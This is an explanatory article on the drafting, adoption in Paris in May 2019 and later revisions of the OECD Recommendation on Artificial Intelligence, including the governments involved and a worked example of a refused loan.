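# The 2019 OECD Ministerial Council Meeting and the Adoption of the AI Principles

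## How the OECD came to draft a text on AI, 2016 to March 2019

The OECD AI Principles are policy guidelines on artificial intelligence that the 36 member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and six other governments accepted in Paris on 22 May 2019. Their formal title is the Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence (below, "the Recommendation"). It was the first text on AI policy that governments had agreed on together. It contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems and five recommendations for governments, none of them legally binding. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China, Russia and India, used the wording in its own non-binding annex.

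### The OECD and its legal instruments

The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of market democracies, with 38 members in 2026. It collects statistics, compares national policies and works out common standards. Its governing body is the Council, made up of ambassadors from the member countries and a representative of the European Commission, according to the OECD's (2024) terms of reference for outside AI experts. Once a year ministers take the ambassadors' places for the Ministerial Council Meeting. They discuss a theme (the digital transition in 2019), try to agree on a joint statement, and adopt instruments that the OECD's committees have prepared. The 2019 meeting produced a declaration on public sector innovation as well as the AI text, according to the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC, 2019). Officials have usually finished negotiating an instrument before it reaches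 the ministers, as they had with the AI text.

Under Article 5 of the OECD's founding convention of 1960, the Council can take decisions and make recommendations. Decisions bind all members unless they provide otherwise, while Recommendations are not legally binding. A government that accepts a Recommendation still makes a political commitment, and the other members expect it to do its best to carry the text out. Both normally need the agreement of all members. A member may abstain, in which case the act does not apply to it, but a single government can block even a Recommendation by objecting.

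Non-members can also accept the AI text. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses the term "Adherents" for both members and non-members that accept it. A non-member that accepts the text makes the same political commitment as a member, without joining the organisation or gaining a seat on the Council. Adherents face no penalty for ignoring the text. The follow-up is a committee report to the Council on implementation, due after five years and regularly after that.

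### The privacy guidelines as a precedent

The OECD made its case for an unenforceable text by pointing to its earlier standards. In its press release on the day of adoption, the OECD (2019) cited its Privacy Guidelines, which it said underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia, and its Principles of Corporate Governance, which the G20 had endorsed.

The privacy guidelines date from 1980 and have the same legal form as the AI text. Their eight principles include limits on collecting personal data, a duty to specify why it is collected, and a right for people to see and correct data held about them. The claim of influence is easy to confirm for some countries. The preamble of Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 and the long title of New Zealand's Privacy Act of 1993 both cite the OECD recommendation. The claim is weaker for Europe. The Council of Europe, a separate human-rights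 organisation, opened a binding data-protection convention for signature in 1981, and the European Union's 1995 data-protection directive named that convention as the text it built on. The United States accepted the OECD guidelines from the start, but by 2019 Congress had still passed no general privacy law for private companies.

The precedent supports the modest claim that a non-binding OECD text can supply wording to governments that already want to legislate, though that wording can take most of a decade to become law. The precedent is poor evidence that such a text leads reluctant governments to act.

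### From a forum to a mandate, 2016 to May 2018

Angel Gurría, then the OECD's Secretary-General, traced the organisation's AI work to Japan's G7 presidency in 2016. He told an audience in Barcelona that Japan had started a debate about the economic and social effects of AI, which the OECD then took up (Gurría, 2019, *Remarks by Angel Gurría*). The OECD held a Technology Foresight Forum on AI in November 2016 and a conference, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", in October 2017. Meanwhile, its staff mapped the technology, its economic effects and the policies that governments were trying out. This research later went into a book, *Artificial Intelligence in Society*. The foreword, by the OECD, lists consistency with discussions at the G7, the G20, the European Union and the United Nations among the book's aims.

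Consistency was a concern by then. Gurría listed national plans or new bodies in China, France, Japan, the United States and the United Arab Emirates, along with sets of principles from companies and engineers' associations. He also described the economic stakes as the OECD saw them, saying that yearly equity investment in AI start-ups had reached 16 billion dollars in 2017, twenty times the 2011 level, and that 14% of jobs in OECD countries were at high risk of automation. The OECD concluded from its research that trust in AI and adoption of it needed a stable international policy environment.

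The Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), renamed the Digital Policy Committee in 2024, acted on this. It descends from a committee on information and computer policy that the Council set up in 1982. National delegates sit on it, and four advisory groups represent business (BIAC), trade unions (TUAC), civil society (CSISAC) and the internet's technical community (ITAC). In May 2018 the CDEP agreed to form an expert group to "scope" principles, aiming for a draft Council Recommendation in 2019.

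The group was asked to find principles that would foster both trust in AI and its adoption. The CDEP wanted a text that would support research and preserve economic incentives to innovate. That framing left little room to ask whether governments should ban some uses of AI altogether, and the adopted text contains no prohibitions. Marc Rotenberg, one of the experts and president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, thought this was a gap. EPIC's *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019) reports that he praised the US government for backing the OECD process but also called for "red lines for certain AI applications".

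### Who sat in the expert group

The group was known as AIGO, short for "AI Group of experts at the OECD". (Since 2022 the abbreviation has referred to a different body, the OECD's permanent Working Party on AI Governance.) Wonki Min, South Korea's vice-minister for science and ICT, chaired the expert group. He also chaired the CDEP, the committee that would judge the group's proposals. The OECD's published membership list has 55 names, including Min's.

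| Delegation | Members | Among them |
|---|---|---|
| 23 national delegations | 31 | Officials, but also professors from Japan and a researcher from Slovenia |
| European Commission | 2 | |
| Business (BIAC) | 4 | IBM, Microsoft |
| Trade unions (TUAC) | 2 | UNI Global Union |
| Civil society (CSISAC) | 2 | Electronic Privacy Information Center |
| Technical community (ITAC) | 1 | IEEE, the engineers' association |
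| Invited experts | 13 | OpenAI, DeepMind, MIT, Harvard, UNESCO, World Privacy Forum |

An OECD flyer from May 2019 gives the number of governments as 20 rather than 23, probably because it counts only OECD members. The other three countries were Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of the six non-members that signed in May 2019 had a delegate on the list, and neither did 16 OECD members, including Italy and Spain. More than half of the 42 governments that accepted the text therefore had no delegate of their own in the group that scoped it. The members among them could still object in the CDEP and the Council, where their agreement was necessary, but the non-members had no vote there.

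The group represented a broad mix of interests, but governments had the most seats and the unions had two of the 55. According to TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a report on the first meeting, the unions came with a list of demands: humans in command of AI systems, a right to an explanation, money for workers whose jobs would change, audits of machine learning for bias, and compulsory testing. They complained that many policy proposals on the social effects of AI covered only education and training.

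The unions got part of what they wanted. TUAC's *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a "fair transition"*, published on the day of adoption, welcomed the inclusion of a "fair transition" for workers and of social dialogue as a means to it. The text left out compulsory testing, and its labour provision does not mention collective bargaining. American business was pleased for a related reason. The United States Council for International Business (USCIB, 2019), whose members had taken part through BIAC, stressed that the principles "are not prescriptive".

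### Four meetings, September 2018 to February 2019

AIGO first met in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018. It had no settled definition of AI to start from. In October 2018 slides titled *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence*, OECD staff noted that definitions varied and offered a loose one, about giving systems "cognitive functions" that let them act appropriately and with foresight. This definition would have been hard to use in a legal instrument because it leaves open what counts as a cognitive function.

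At the second Paris meeting, in November, the group set up two subgroups, one to define an AI system and the other to describe its lifecycle. Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner of Mexico's telecommunications regulator, and Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher from Slovenia, moderated the first. Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation and Nozha Boujemaa of INRIA, the French computer science institute, led the second. The third meeting took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, alongside a congress on AI policy. The World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group; WPF delegate* gives the dates as 15 to 17 January 2019.

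The definition subgroup started from a standard textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. *The technical landscape*, a chapter of the OECD's 2019 book, sets out the result. An AI system has sensors that collect data from an environment, an "operational logic" that turns the data into an output based on given objectives, and actuators that change the environment. Sensors and actuators may be machines or people. In credit scoring, for example, the system takes in records of past borrowers and human-written rules, builds a statistical model from them, and uses the model to score an applicant. The score influences the environment by affecting whether the applicant gets a loan.

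The Emirati AI ministry hosted the fourth and last meeting in Dubai on 8 and 9 February 2019, just before the World Government Summit. According to Juárez Mojica's report to his own agency (2019), the members spent a day and a half going exhaustively through the text and structure of the latest version of "Scoping Principles to Foster Trust in and Adoption of AI", and approved it "en lo general" (in general terms). The definition and its diagrams were to go into an annex. Two weeks later, Gurría said the group had agreed on a set of proposed values and policies, with transparency and accountability at the core, and that he hoped governments would adopt guidelines by the middle of the year.

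### What the committee changed, and its approval in March

AIGO was an informal group of experts, and its paper had no formal standing. The CDEP turned the group's output into a draft Recommendation in consultation with other OECD bodies. The OECD published the paper, *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, on 15 November 2019, six months after ministers had adopted the Recommendation.

The changes are easiest to trace in the definitions. The experts' definition of an AI system, as reproduced in the OECD's book, has three sentences. The first defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The second describes how the system uses inputs from machines or people to perceive an environment, abstracts those perceptions into a model, and uses the model to formulate options. The third adds that AI systems vary in autonomy.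 The adopted text keeps the first and third sentences almost word for word and omits the second.

This made the definition shorter and less dependent on one picture of how AI works, which suited a text that the OECD wanted to last. It also removed any mention of inputs. The Council revised the definition in November 2023, partly, according to the OECD, to underscore the role of input from humans or machines.

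The experts ended the first phase of the lifecycle with "model building and interpretation", and a smaller cut removed "interpretation" from the adopted text. The word here meant running a model to get an output, so the cut does not concern people's ability to understand AI systems, which the Recommendation covers in a separate principle.

The CDEP approved the final draft at a special meeting in Paris on 14 and 15 March 2019, ten months after it had decided to form the group. Pam Dixon, director of the World Privacy Forum and a member of AIGO, attended the meeting. Dixon (2019), in *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final*, wrote that the approval came at about four o'clock on the Friday afternoon. She judged the text strong on human rights and privacy, and said only time would tell whether it would match the reach of the OECD's privacy guidelines. The Council still had to adopt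 the draft.

Because the text was drafted quickly, it lacked detail. The Conference toward AI Network Society, a Japanese government panel, observed in *報告書２０１９概要* (2019), the outline of its yearly report, that the Recommendation is limited to principles and general explanations of them. The CDEP was to take up concrete measures separately, from July 2019.

### The European Commission's parallel guidelines

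A European group was working on much the same problem and produced more practical guidance. On 8 April 2019, about three weeks after the CDEP's approval, the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written by 52 experts it had selected. According to the Japanese panel's outline, the guidelines state that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The experts derived seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability, from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They also attached a list of questions that organisations could use to assess their own systems, and the Commission planned to finalise a revised version of the list in 2020.

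The two groups knew of each other's work. Two Commission officials sat in AIGO, and both texts are built around the phrase "trustworthy AI". Neither text was binding. The European guidelines were the advice of an expert group, while the OECD's draft had passed through a committee of government delegates and was due to go to ministers. The Commission also backed the OECD text.

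## The Paris meeting of 22-23 May 2019 and the governments that joined

The CDEP's draft reached the ministers just under ten weeks after the committee approved it. Slovakia chaired their meeting, with Canada and South Korea as vice-chairs. Countries put themselves forward for the chair, which does not rotate, and Slovakia, an OECD member since 2000, had never held it before. Slovakia chose the theme, "Harnessing Digital Transition for Sustainable Development", which the Council approved in October 2018, when the AI experts had met only once.

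*Informácia o realizácii predsedníctva SR v Rade Organizácie pre hospodársku spoluprácu* (2019) gives a detailed account of the two days. The Slovak Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs wrote it for a government council on exports and investment. It is a flattering account by the event's host, but it records disagreements that the OECD's communiqués leave out.

### The ceremony on 22 May

Slovakia's prime minister, Peter Pellegrini, opened the meeting with Gurría. Pellegrini's theme was "digital humanism", the idea that people should be at the centre of the digital revolution. Gurría then introduced the AI Recommendation, the members adopted it, and Pellegrini congratulated them on a "tangible, timely and relevant" result. The OECD's economic forecast and the ministers' debates came afterwards.

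Richard Raši, a Slovak deputy prime minister, said afterwards that the Recommendation had put digital humanism into practice. The text does call for a "human-centric approach" to AI, but the overlap probably owes little to Slovakia, because the CDEP approved the draft in March, the same month Pellegrini presented digital humanism at an OECD summit.

The members adopted three more instruments over a working lunch: revised Codes of Liberalisation, which commit them to freeing capital movements and trade in services; a recommendation against corruption in state-owned companies; and the declaration on public sector innovation, which four partner countries also joined. Gurría considered the AI text the most important result of the meeting. According to the Slovak Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs, he thought globally respected principles were better than trying to regulate a technology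 that was moving too fast.

AI also came up in the smaller discussion groups. Wonki Min, who had chaired the group of AI experts, led the discussion on data governance, and the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios was one of the main speakers. The group on competition discussed whether the data that large platforms hold could keep new firms out of markets that depend on AI.

### A one-page statement

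Disputes over climate and trade had prevented members from agreeing on a joint statement at the two previous ministerial meetings. Slovakia badly wanted one in 2019, and when negotiations began that April, it tried to limit the text to the digital questions on the agenda and what the OECD could contribute to them.

The outcome, the OECD's *2019 Ministerial Council Statement* (2019), is one page long. It lists the four instruments, and in a single sentence ministers ask the OECD to keep supplying analysis and expertise on the digital transition. The Slovak government presented this as a success that the members had failed to achieve for two years. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body, counted 2019 as the third year in a row without a "comprehensive high-level Statement", because ministers had agreed only on a list of texts prepared in advance. The two accounts can both be true, since Slovakia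 got its consensus by leaving out nearly everything the members disagreed about.

The disputed subjects went into a second, longer document, the OECD's *Statement of the MCM 2019 Chair* (2019), which gives the chair's own understanding of who agreed to what. The first of its two parts covers points on which the chair found "general agreement of All Members", among them AI, taxation of the digital economy, competition, and privacy and data. The second covers points that only "a prevailing number of Members" supported, including climate, trade, the future of work, and the use of digital technology for development.

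In the climate paragraph, only the prevailing number of members acknowledge the "fundamental importance" of the Paris Agreement, and further work is left to the members "committed to the implementation" of the agreement. The chair did not name the other members, but the United States was almost certainly one of them, since President Trump had announced in 2017 that the country would leave the agreement.

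The future of work appears in the second part even though every member had just adopted an AI text that asks governments to ensure a "fair transition for workers". The chair's paragraph goes further and calls, for example, for changes to social protection systems, which the 2019 Recommendation does not mention. The Recommendation also has nothing on climate targets or tariffs. Unanimity on AI was easier to reach because the text asked for little on the subjects that divided these governments.

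### The 42 governments

The chair's statement names the 36 members, and the OECD press release of 22 May names the six non-members.

| Group | Governments |
|---|---|
| OECD members in the European Union (23) | Austria, Belgium, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom |
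| Other members in Europe and the Middle East (5) | Iceland, Israel, Norway, Switzerland, Turkey |
| Members in the Americas (4) | Canada, Chile, Mexico, United States |
| Members in Asia and the Pacific (4) | Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea |
| Non-members (6) | Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru, Romania |

The European Union took part in the meeting but is not one of the 42 governments that joined. Four of its 28 member states at the time did not join either: Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus and Malta. *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels news service Agence Europe, noted the absence of the first three.

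The OECD Council adopted the Recommendation by agreement, which committed the members, and the six non-members adhered to it. No member abstained, and all 36 appear in the list of Adherents that the OECD attached to its 2020 edition of the text. The Recommendation is not a treaty and did not require signatures, but many reports said that the governments signed it. The National Observer's *Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence* (2019), a Canadian report from Paris, said that the countries' representatives "put their signatures to" a four-page document. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that the members voted and the non-members signed. The OECD may have encouraged this by writing in its press release that the countries "signed up to" the principles.

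Sources from that month also differ on which non-members had adhered. An OECD flyer (2019) names countries "including Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Costa Rica" but not Peru or Romania. TUAC named the same four on the day of adoption. By 30 May, the OECD (2019) was using the flyer's sentence with all six names. Peru and Romania may have confirmed after the flyer was printed, but this is a guess. The press release and the 2020 list both include all six, so 42 is the right total for 22 May.

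### Why these six non-members?

All six were joining the OECD or trying to. Colombia had an accession agreement and was waiting for ratification to finish. Costa Rica was still going through the accession process. Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Romania had applied and were waiting for the members to open talks. Bulgaria and Croatia, which were not among the six, were also at that stage.

The members had been arguing about these applications for three years. At a working breakfast on 23 May, Gurría urged them to decide. He said all six applicants had made good progress in accepting OECD legal instruments, and the Slovak Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs recorded how many each had accepted.

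| Applicant | OECD instruments accepted by May 2019 | Adhered to the AI text on 22 May? |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 74 | Yes |
| Argentina | 45 | Yes |
| Romania | 42 | Yes |
| Peru | 41 | Yes |
| Croatia | 18 | No |
| Bulgaria | 9 | No |

Two thirds of the members that spoke wanted an early decision on enlargement. The United States was willing to start talks only with Argentina and Romania, and gave no timetable for the other four applicants. Trump had spoken favourably of Brazil's bid when President Bolsonaro visited Washington in March, but the American position at the OECD had not changed. The US delegation said that enlargement was not among its main priorities, and Gurría replied that the United States should stop hiding behind the OECD and tell the six applicants so itself.

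Accepting one more instrument was an easy way for an applicant in this position to show that it already behaved like a member. This probably helps explain why the six adhered on the first day, though none of the governments gave this reason in the OECD's or Slovakia's account of the meeting.

The other non-members fit this inference fairly well. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had sent delegates to the expert group, and the Emirates had hosted its last meeting. None of the three had an active bid for OECD membership, and none adhered in May 2019. The six non-members that did adhere had no delegates in the group. Among non-members, an interest in joining the OECD therefore predicted adherence better than helping to draft the principles did.

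Croatia and Bulgaria had also applied to join the OECD, but they did not adhere to the Principles. They had accepted far fewer OECD instruments than the other four applicants, so perhaps applying led to adherence only where a government was already working seriously through the OECD's standards. That explanation fits, but six applicants are too few to test it, and a government that accepts many instruments may simply have more officials to process them. Neither country is on the list of non-member Adherents as of December 2023 in the OECD's (2024) report to its Council.

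Colombia and Costa Rica have since joined the OECD. Romania was still waiting on 30 November 2026, when Dumitrescu (2026) wrote in *România ar putea deveni membră OCDE până la sfârșitul anului 2026* that it could become a member by the end of the year.

### Why the Trump administration agreed

American support mattered most, because the United States was home to the largest technology companies and could have blocked the text. That support also looked the least certain to outsiders, because the Trump administration had been pulling back from international agreements. A week earlier, it had declined to join the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and technology companies to act against terrorist content online.

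Kratsios, then deputy assistant to the president for technology policy, set out the official reasons in a speech at the OECD. The Trump White House's *Speeches, Testimony, and Interviews* dates the speech to 22 May, the day before the adoption, and the text reproduced in the database LittleSis is consistent with that date ("Tomorrow, we will unveil the OECD Recommendations on AI"). He presented the Recommendation as a commitment by "like-minded democracies" that closely matched the American AI Initiative, which Trump had launched by executive order in February. He also warned that rushing into "onerous and duplicative regulations" would give authoritarian governments an advantage.

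Kratsios said that the text called for "flexible, light touch policy environments" and reaffirmed a commitment to "free, fair, and reciprocal markets", but neither phrase appears in it. Under the Recommendation, governments should review and adapt their rules "to encourage innovation and competition", which allows light regulation but does not require it. Kratsios did not mention social justice or labour rights, which the text lists among the values that AI actors should respect. The wording was loose enough for the White House to read it as support for deregulation and for the trade unions to read it as a first step towards stronger rules.

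The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency in the US Commerce Department that handles internet policy, gave a more practical reason for the United States to work through the OECD. Fiona Alexander, its head of international affairs, wrote in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (2019) that OECD members share democratic values and a commitment to innovation, so the United States could "continue to promote a pro-innovation agenda" there.

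An unnamed OECD official told the National Observer more bluntly that the Americans wanted to keep some control over international agreements on technology and worried that Europeans were becoming the world's rule-setters. The worry dated from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018 and also binds many foreign companies. This is one official's account of another party's motives, but it fits Alexander's remarks about the venue and Kratsios's about regulation. The timing also makes it plausible, since the European Commission had published its own AI guidelines six weeks earlier.

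Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's digital economy policy division, told the same newspaper that the United States had compromised with other countries and stakeholders throughout the negotiations, but she did not say what the compromises were.

The United States also gave up little by agreeing. Fortune (2019) called the principles "mostly fluffy stuff", comparable to Trump's own executive order, but thought it "undeniably better" for the country to join such frameworks than to stay out, and credited Kratsios's influence. The trade publication Next TV's *Trump Administration Backs International AI Stewardship Principles* found the decision unsurprising, since American officials had helped to write the text. These accounts suggest that refusing would have left leadership to Europe.

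### Business, unions and civil society

Business groups were the most satisfied. Peter Robinson, the head of USCIB (2019), praised the safeguards for "human-centered values" and looked forward to members and non-members adopting the principles. BSA (2019), the software industry's association, called the text a positive international step.

The unions had wanted more from the meeting as a whole. On 20 May the plenary of TUAC (2019) had asked ministers for a policy roadmap that included social protection and the same rights for all forms of work, but the one-page statement contains no such roadmap. The unions approved of the AI text but treated it as a beginning and listed what was still missing. TUAC wanted transparency about the algorithms that set prices, and so wages, on online platforms. It asked who is liable when a machine harms a worker's health, and called for protection of the data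 that employers collect on their staff. It also wanted stronger bargaining rights and a seat for unions at the AI Policy Observatory, which the OECD was setting up to track how governments carried out the principles.

Civil society groups welcomed the Principles but noted that stricter texts existed. The Open Society Archives' *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* announced the adoption and also mentioned the 2018 Universal Guidelines for AI, which more than 250 experts and 60 organisations had endorsed. Those guidelines would prohibit secret profiling and forbid governments to give their citizens a general-purpose score. The Recommendation contains neither ban, and Rotenberg of EPIC had this gap in mind when he asked for red lines.

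### China's absence

China, which is not an OECD member, could still have adhered to the principles but did not. Several reports focused on its absence. The MIT Technology Review's *America and its economic allies announce a democratic vision for AI* contrasted the principles with China's use of face recognition and its surveillance of ethnic groups associated with dissent. Kratsios made the same contrast in his speech, inviting "every nation that shares our values" to join.

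Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, told the National Observer that "our ambition goes far beyond our membership." Gurría hoped that the G20's leaders would make the Recommendation a global standard by backing it at their summit in Japan. China, a G20 member, accepted the principles through the group in June.

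## What the text says, and what was changed in 2023 and 2024

The Recommendation is about four pages long. It begins with five definitions, continues with the five principles and the five recommendations to governments, and ends with instructions to the CDEP. The Council has revised it twice. On 8 November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, and on 3 May 2024, at that year's ministerial meeting, it amended much of the rest. All ten principles and recommendations remain, three under new headings.

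### The definition of an AI system

The definition that the OECD adopted in 2019, which kept most of the experts' wording, differs from the 2023 version on five points.

| Element | 2019 | Since November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" |
| Input | No mention | The system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | The same three plus "content", all given as examples |
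| Environment that the system influences | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" |
| How systems differ | Autonomy | Autonomy and "adaptiveness after deployment" |

The change to the objectives matters most. The OECD explained in a post on the update that an objective is explicit when a developer programs it in, and implicit when it is the unstated purpose of rules that people wrote or when the system learns it. A self-driving car that follows traffic rules serves the aim of protecting lives, although nobody programmed that aim into it. ChatGPT learns its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback. Before the change, a lawyer could have argued that such objectives were not "human-defined" and that the Recommendation therefore did not cover chatbots.

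The new phrase about input partly restores the sentence that the CDEP cut from the experts' definition in 2019. The OECD gives the example of an object-recognition system, which takes the pixels of an image as input and passes them through a neural network to infer its output, a label for the object.

"Content" refers to the text, images and video that generative AI produces. The OECD regards content as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision, so in its view the 2019 definition already covered generative AI and adding the word only makes this explicit. The OECD also replaced "real" with "physical" because contrasting "real" with "virtual" wrongly implied that virtual environments are not real. "Adaptiveness" covers systems that keep changing in use, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user.

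The members made these changes before finishing their five-year review of the whole text. The European Union and Japan were working on their own AI policies, and the OECD wanted the definitions to match. The committee approved the new wording on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it about three weeks later.

The 2024 revision also simplified the definition of the AI lifecycle into a single list of steps, from planning to decommissioning. One step is now to build a model or adapt an existing one, which fits companies that start from a model someone else has trained. The definition of AI actors did not change.

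### The five principles

The Council recommends that Adherents "promote and implement" the principles, and it calls on all AI actors to do the same according to their roles. Many AI actors are companies, but only governments made a commitment, so a principle affects a company only if a government acts on it or the company chooses to follow it.

Under Principle 1.1, on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, all stakeholders, meaning everyone involved in AI systems or affected by them, should "proactively engage in responsible stewardship" of AI for good ends, such as greater human capabilities, less inequality and the protection of nature. Read literally, this applies even to people harmed by an AI system. In 2024 the Council added "environmental sustainability" to the aims. The OECD (2024) had proposed this in an April report to the Council, citing the energy and water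 that AI computing uses. Since the principle already mentioned natural environments, the addition mostly changes the emphasis.

Under principle 1.2, AI actors should uphold human rights, democratic values and the rule of law from a system's design to its retirement. The values listed include privacy, non-discrimination, social justice and labour rights. AI actors should also set up safeguards, such as "capacity for human determination" in the 2019 text. The 2024 revision changed this example to "human agency and oversight". It also extended the safeguards to misuse, whether intentional or not, and to uses outside a system's intended purpose. It added that AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI, while respecting freedom of expression.

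The OECD's report to the Council linked these additions to generative AI, which can produce convincing false content, and to how easily people can turn adaptable systems to new tasks, including cyber-attacks. The principle's heading was "Human-centred values and fairness" in 2019, and the new heading also names the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and privacy.

Principle 1.3, on transparency and explainability, is the most specific about what people should be told. AI actors should provide "meaningful information" so that people understand AI systems in general and know when they are dealing with one, including at work. People affected by a system should be able to understand the outcome, and those adversely affected should be able to challenge it. The 2024 revision added that the general information should cover systems' "capabilities and limitations", and it rewrote the provisions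 on individual outcomes.

Principle 1.4 concerns robustness, security and safety. AI systems should function appropriately in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions, without posing an "unreasonable safety risk". Under the 2019 version, AI actors were also expected to manage risks systematically and to ensure traceability by keeping track of the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system, so that its results could be analysed later. In 2024 the Council moved both duties to principle 1.5 because they apply to all the principles.

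The Council then added two provisions to principle 1.4. Under the first, there should be mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or decommission a system safely if it risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD's report connected this provision to discussions at the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023, about humans losing control of AI. Under the second, there should be mechanisms to strengthen "information integrity" where technically feasible. Neither provision specifies who should build the mechanisms, so developers and the companies that use their systems have to settle that between them.

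Principle 1.5, which makes AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems and for respecting the other principles, was a single sentence in 2019. The Council moved traceability and risk management into it, and it is now the longest of the five. The Council also added "responsible business conduct" and co-operation with suppliers, users and other stakeholders, who, according to the OECD's report, could include investors and rights holders. The list of risks now includes labour rights and intellectual property, which had become a much bigger concern with generative AI. "Bias" became "harmful bias", which the report explains as bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination or that reinforces stereotypes and inequalities.

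### The five recommendations to governments

The second half of the text is addressed to governments and is less demanding. For example, governments need only "consider" acting on research funding, data sharing and controlled testing.

| Recommendation | What governments should do (2019) | What the 2024 revision added or changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Research and development | Consider long-term public investment and encourage private investment, including in open datasets | Open science and open-source tools |
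| 2.2 Digital ecosystem | Foster access to digital technology, infrastructure and ways of sharing AI knowledge | Explicit mention of data, computing power and connectivity; an ecosystem that is inclusive and sustainable |
| 2.3 Policy environment | Ease the move from research to use, consider controlled testing, and adapt rules to encourage innovation and competition | Rules based on outcomes; co-operation between jurisdictions |
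| 2.4 Skills and work | Equip people with skills and take steps to ensure a fair transition for workers | Social protection for displaced workers; better public services |
| 2.5 International co-operation | Advance the principles together, share knowledge, and promote global technical standards and comparable measurements | "Indicators" instead of "metrics" |

The call in 2.3 for co-operation between jurisdictions responds to the growing number of national AI policies. The aim is "interoperable" governance, which *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD post on the 2024 update, describes as rules that may differ between countries but do not conflict. The text also mentions social protection, a subject that in 2019 appeared only in the part of the chair's statement that some members did not support.

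### A refused loan

Suppose a bank buys a credit model from a software company, adapts it to its own records and uses it to assess a woman's loan application. The model predicts that she is likely to default, and the bank turns her down.

The model easily fits the 2019 definition, since people set its objective and its prediction influences whether the applicant gets the money. The bank is an AI actor because it deploys and operates the system, and the software company is one because it built the model. A credit bureau that supplied the data is probably one too, since data collection is part of the lifecycle, although the text does not define an "active" role. The applicant is a stakeholder but not an AI actor.

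Under principle 1.3 of the 2019 text, a bank that refuses a woman a loan because of an AI system's prediction should tell her that it used an AI system and enable her to understand the refusal. Because the refusal harms her, she should also be able to challenge it using plain information on "the factors, and the logic" behind the prediction. A good explanation might be that her debts are high relative to her income and that the model treats this as a strong sign of default.

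How much of this she gets depends on two qualifiers. The information should be "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art", a phrase that appears in four of the five principles. If the model is a large neural network, the bank could argue that no reliable method exists for tracing one prediction to particular factors, and give her only a general list of the model's inputs. The principle does not require the bank to use a simpler model that it could explain. The state of the art can also help her, because better methods of explanation raise the standard that the bank should meet. The text does not specify who decides between these readings.

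A bank customer should have the information she needs to challenge an AI system's result, but the text names nobody who must hear her challenge, sets no deadline and provides no remedy. Human review is one possible safeguard under principle 1.2, but only if appropriate to the context. If she suspects discrimination, the provisions on traceability and bias help her somewhat. The bank should be able to analyse how the system reached its result and respond to an "inquiry", though the text does not specify whether a customer's letter counts as one.

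The bank and the software company are both accountable for the system "based on their roles", but the principle has no rule for dividing responsibility between them. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, an OECD commentary on the principle, distinguishes accountability from liability, which concerns legal consequences. An accountable organisation ensures that its systems work properly, can show this through documentation or audits, and acts to improve future outcomes. The bank could satisfy this by correcting its model for future applicants without reconsidering her loan. For a remedy, she would need binding law such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene.

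The 2024 revision changed what she can expect, partly for the worse. Under the current OECD text, the information she should receive also includes the sources of the data, and the plain explanation extends to everyone the system affects, whether or not the result harmed them. But the bank now needs to give that explanation only "where feasible and useful". The provision on challenges no longer mentions plain language, factors or logic, and covers only information that enables her to challenge the output. The OECD's list of amendments describes these changes as a clarification.

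*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that does not or cannot work as intended, cites criticism by the advocacy group CAIDP that the update weakened the language on contesting adverse decisions and on combating algorithmic bias. The criticism is fair on contesting decisions, since a loan applicant no longer has an explicit claim to a plain explanation of the model's reasoning. The criticism on bias is presumably aimed at the new word "harmful". That change affects the applicant less, because discrimination against a loan applicant is harmful bias under the OECD's own explanation.

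### Is the text too vague?

Many readers have found the principles too general to have much effect, as Fortune did in May 2019. Gasparotti (2019), in *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, found no major difference in substance between the OECD text and the European Commission's guidelines of April 2019, but judged the Commission's clearer and more detailed.

The consultant Roger Clarke tested the text against 50 principles he had distilled from earlier documents on responsible AI. *The European Union has published new guidelines on developing ethical AI* (Jevan, 2019) quotes a message in which Clarke says the text scored 40%, when he had expected 50 to 70%. His test mainly shows how many subjects the text leaves out, rather than how vague it is about the subjects it covers.

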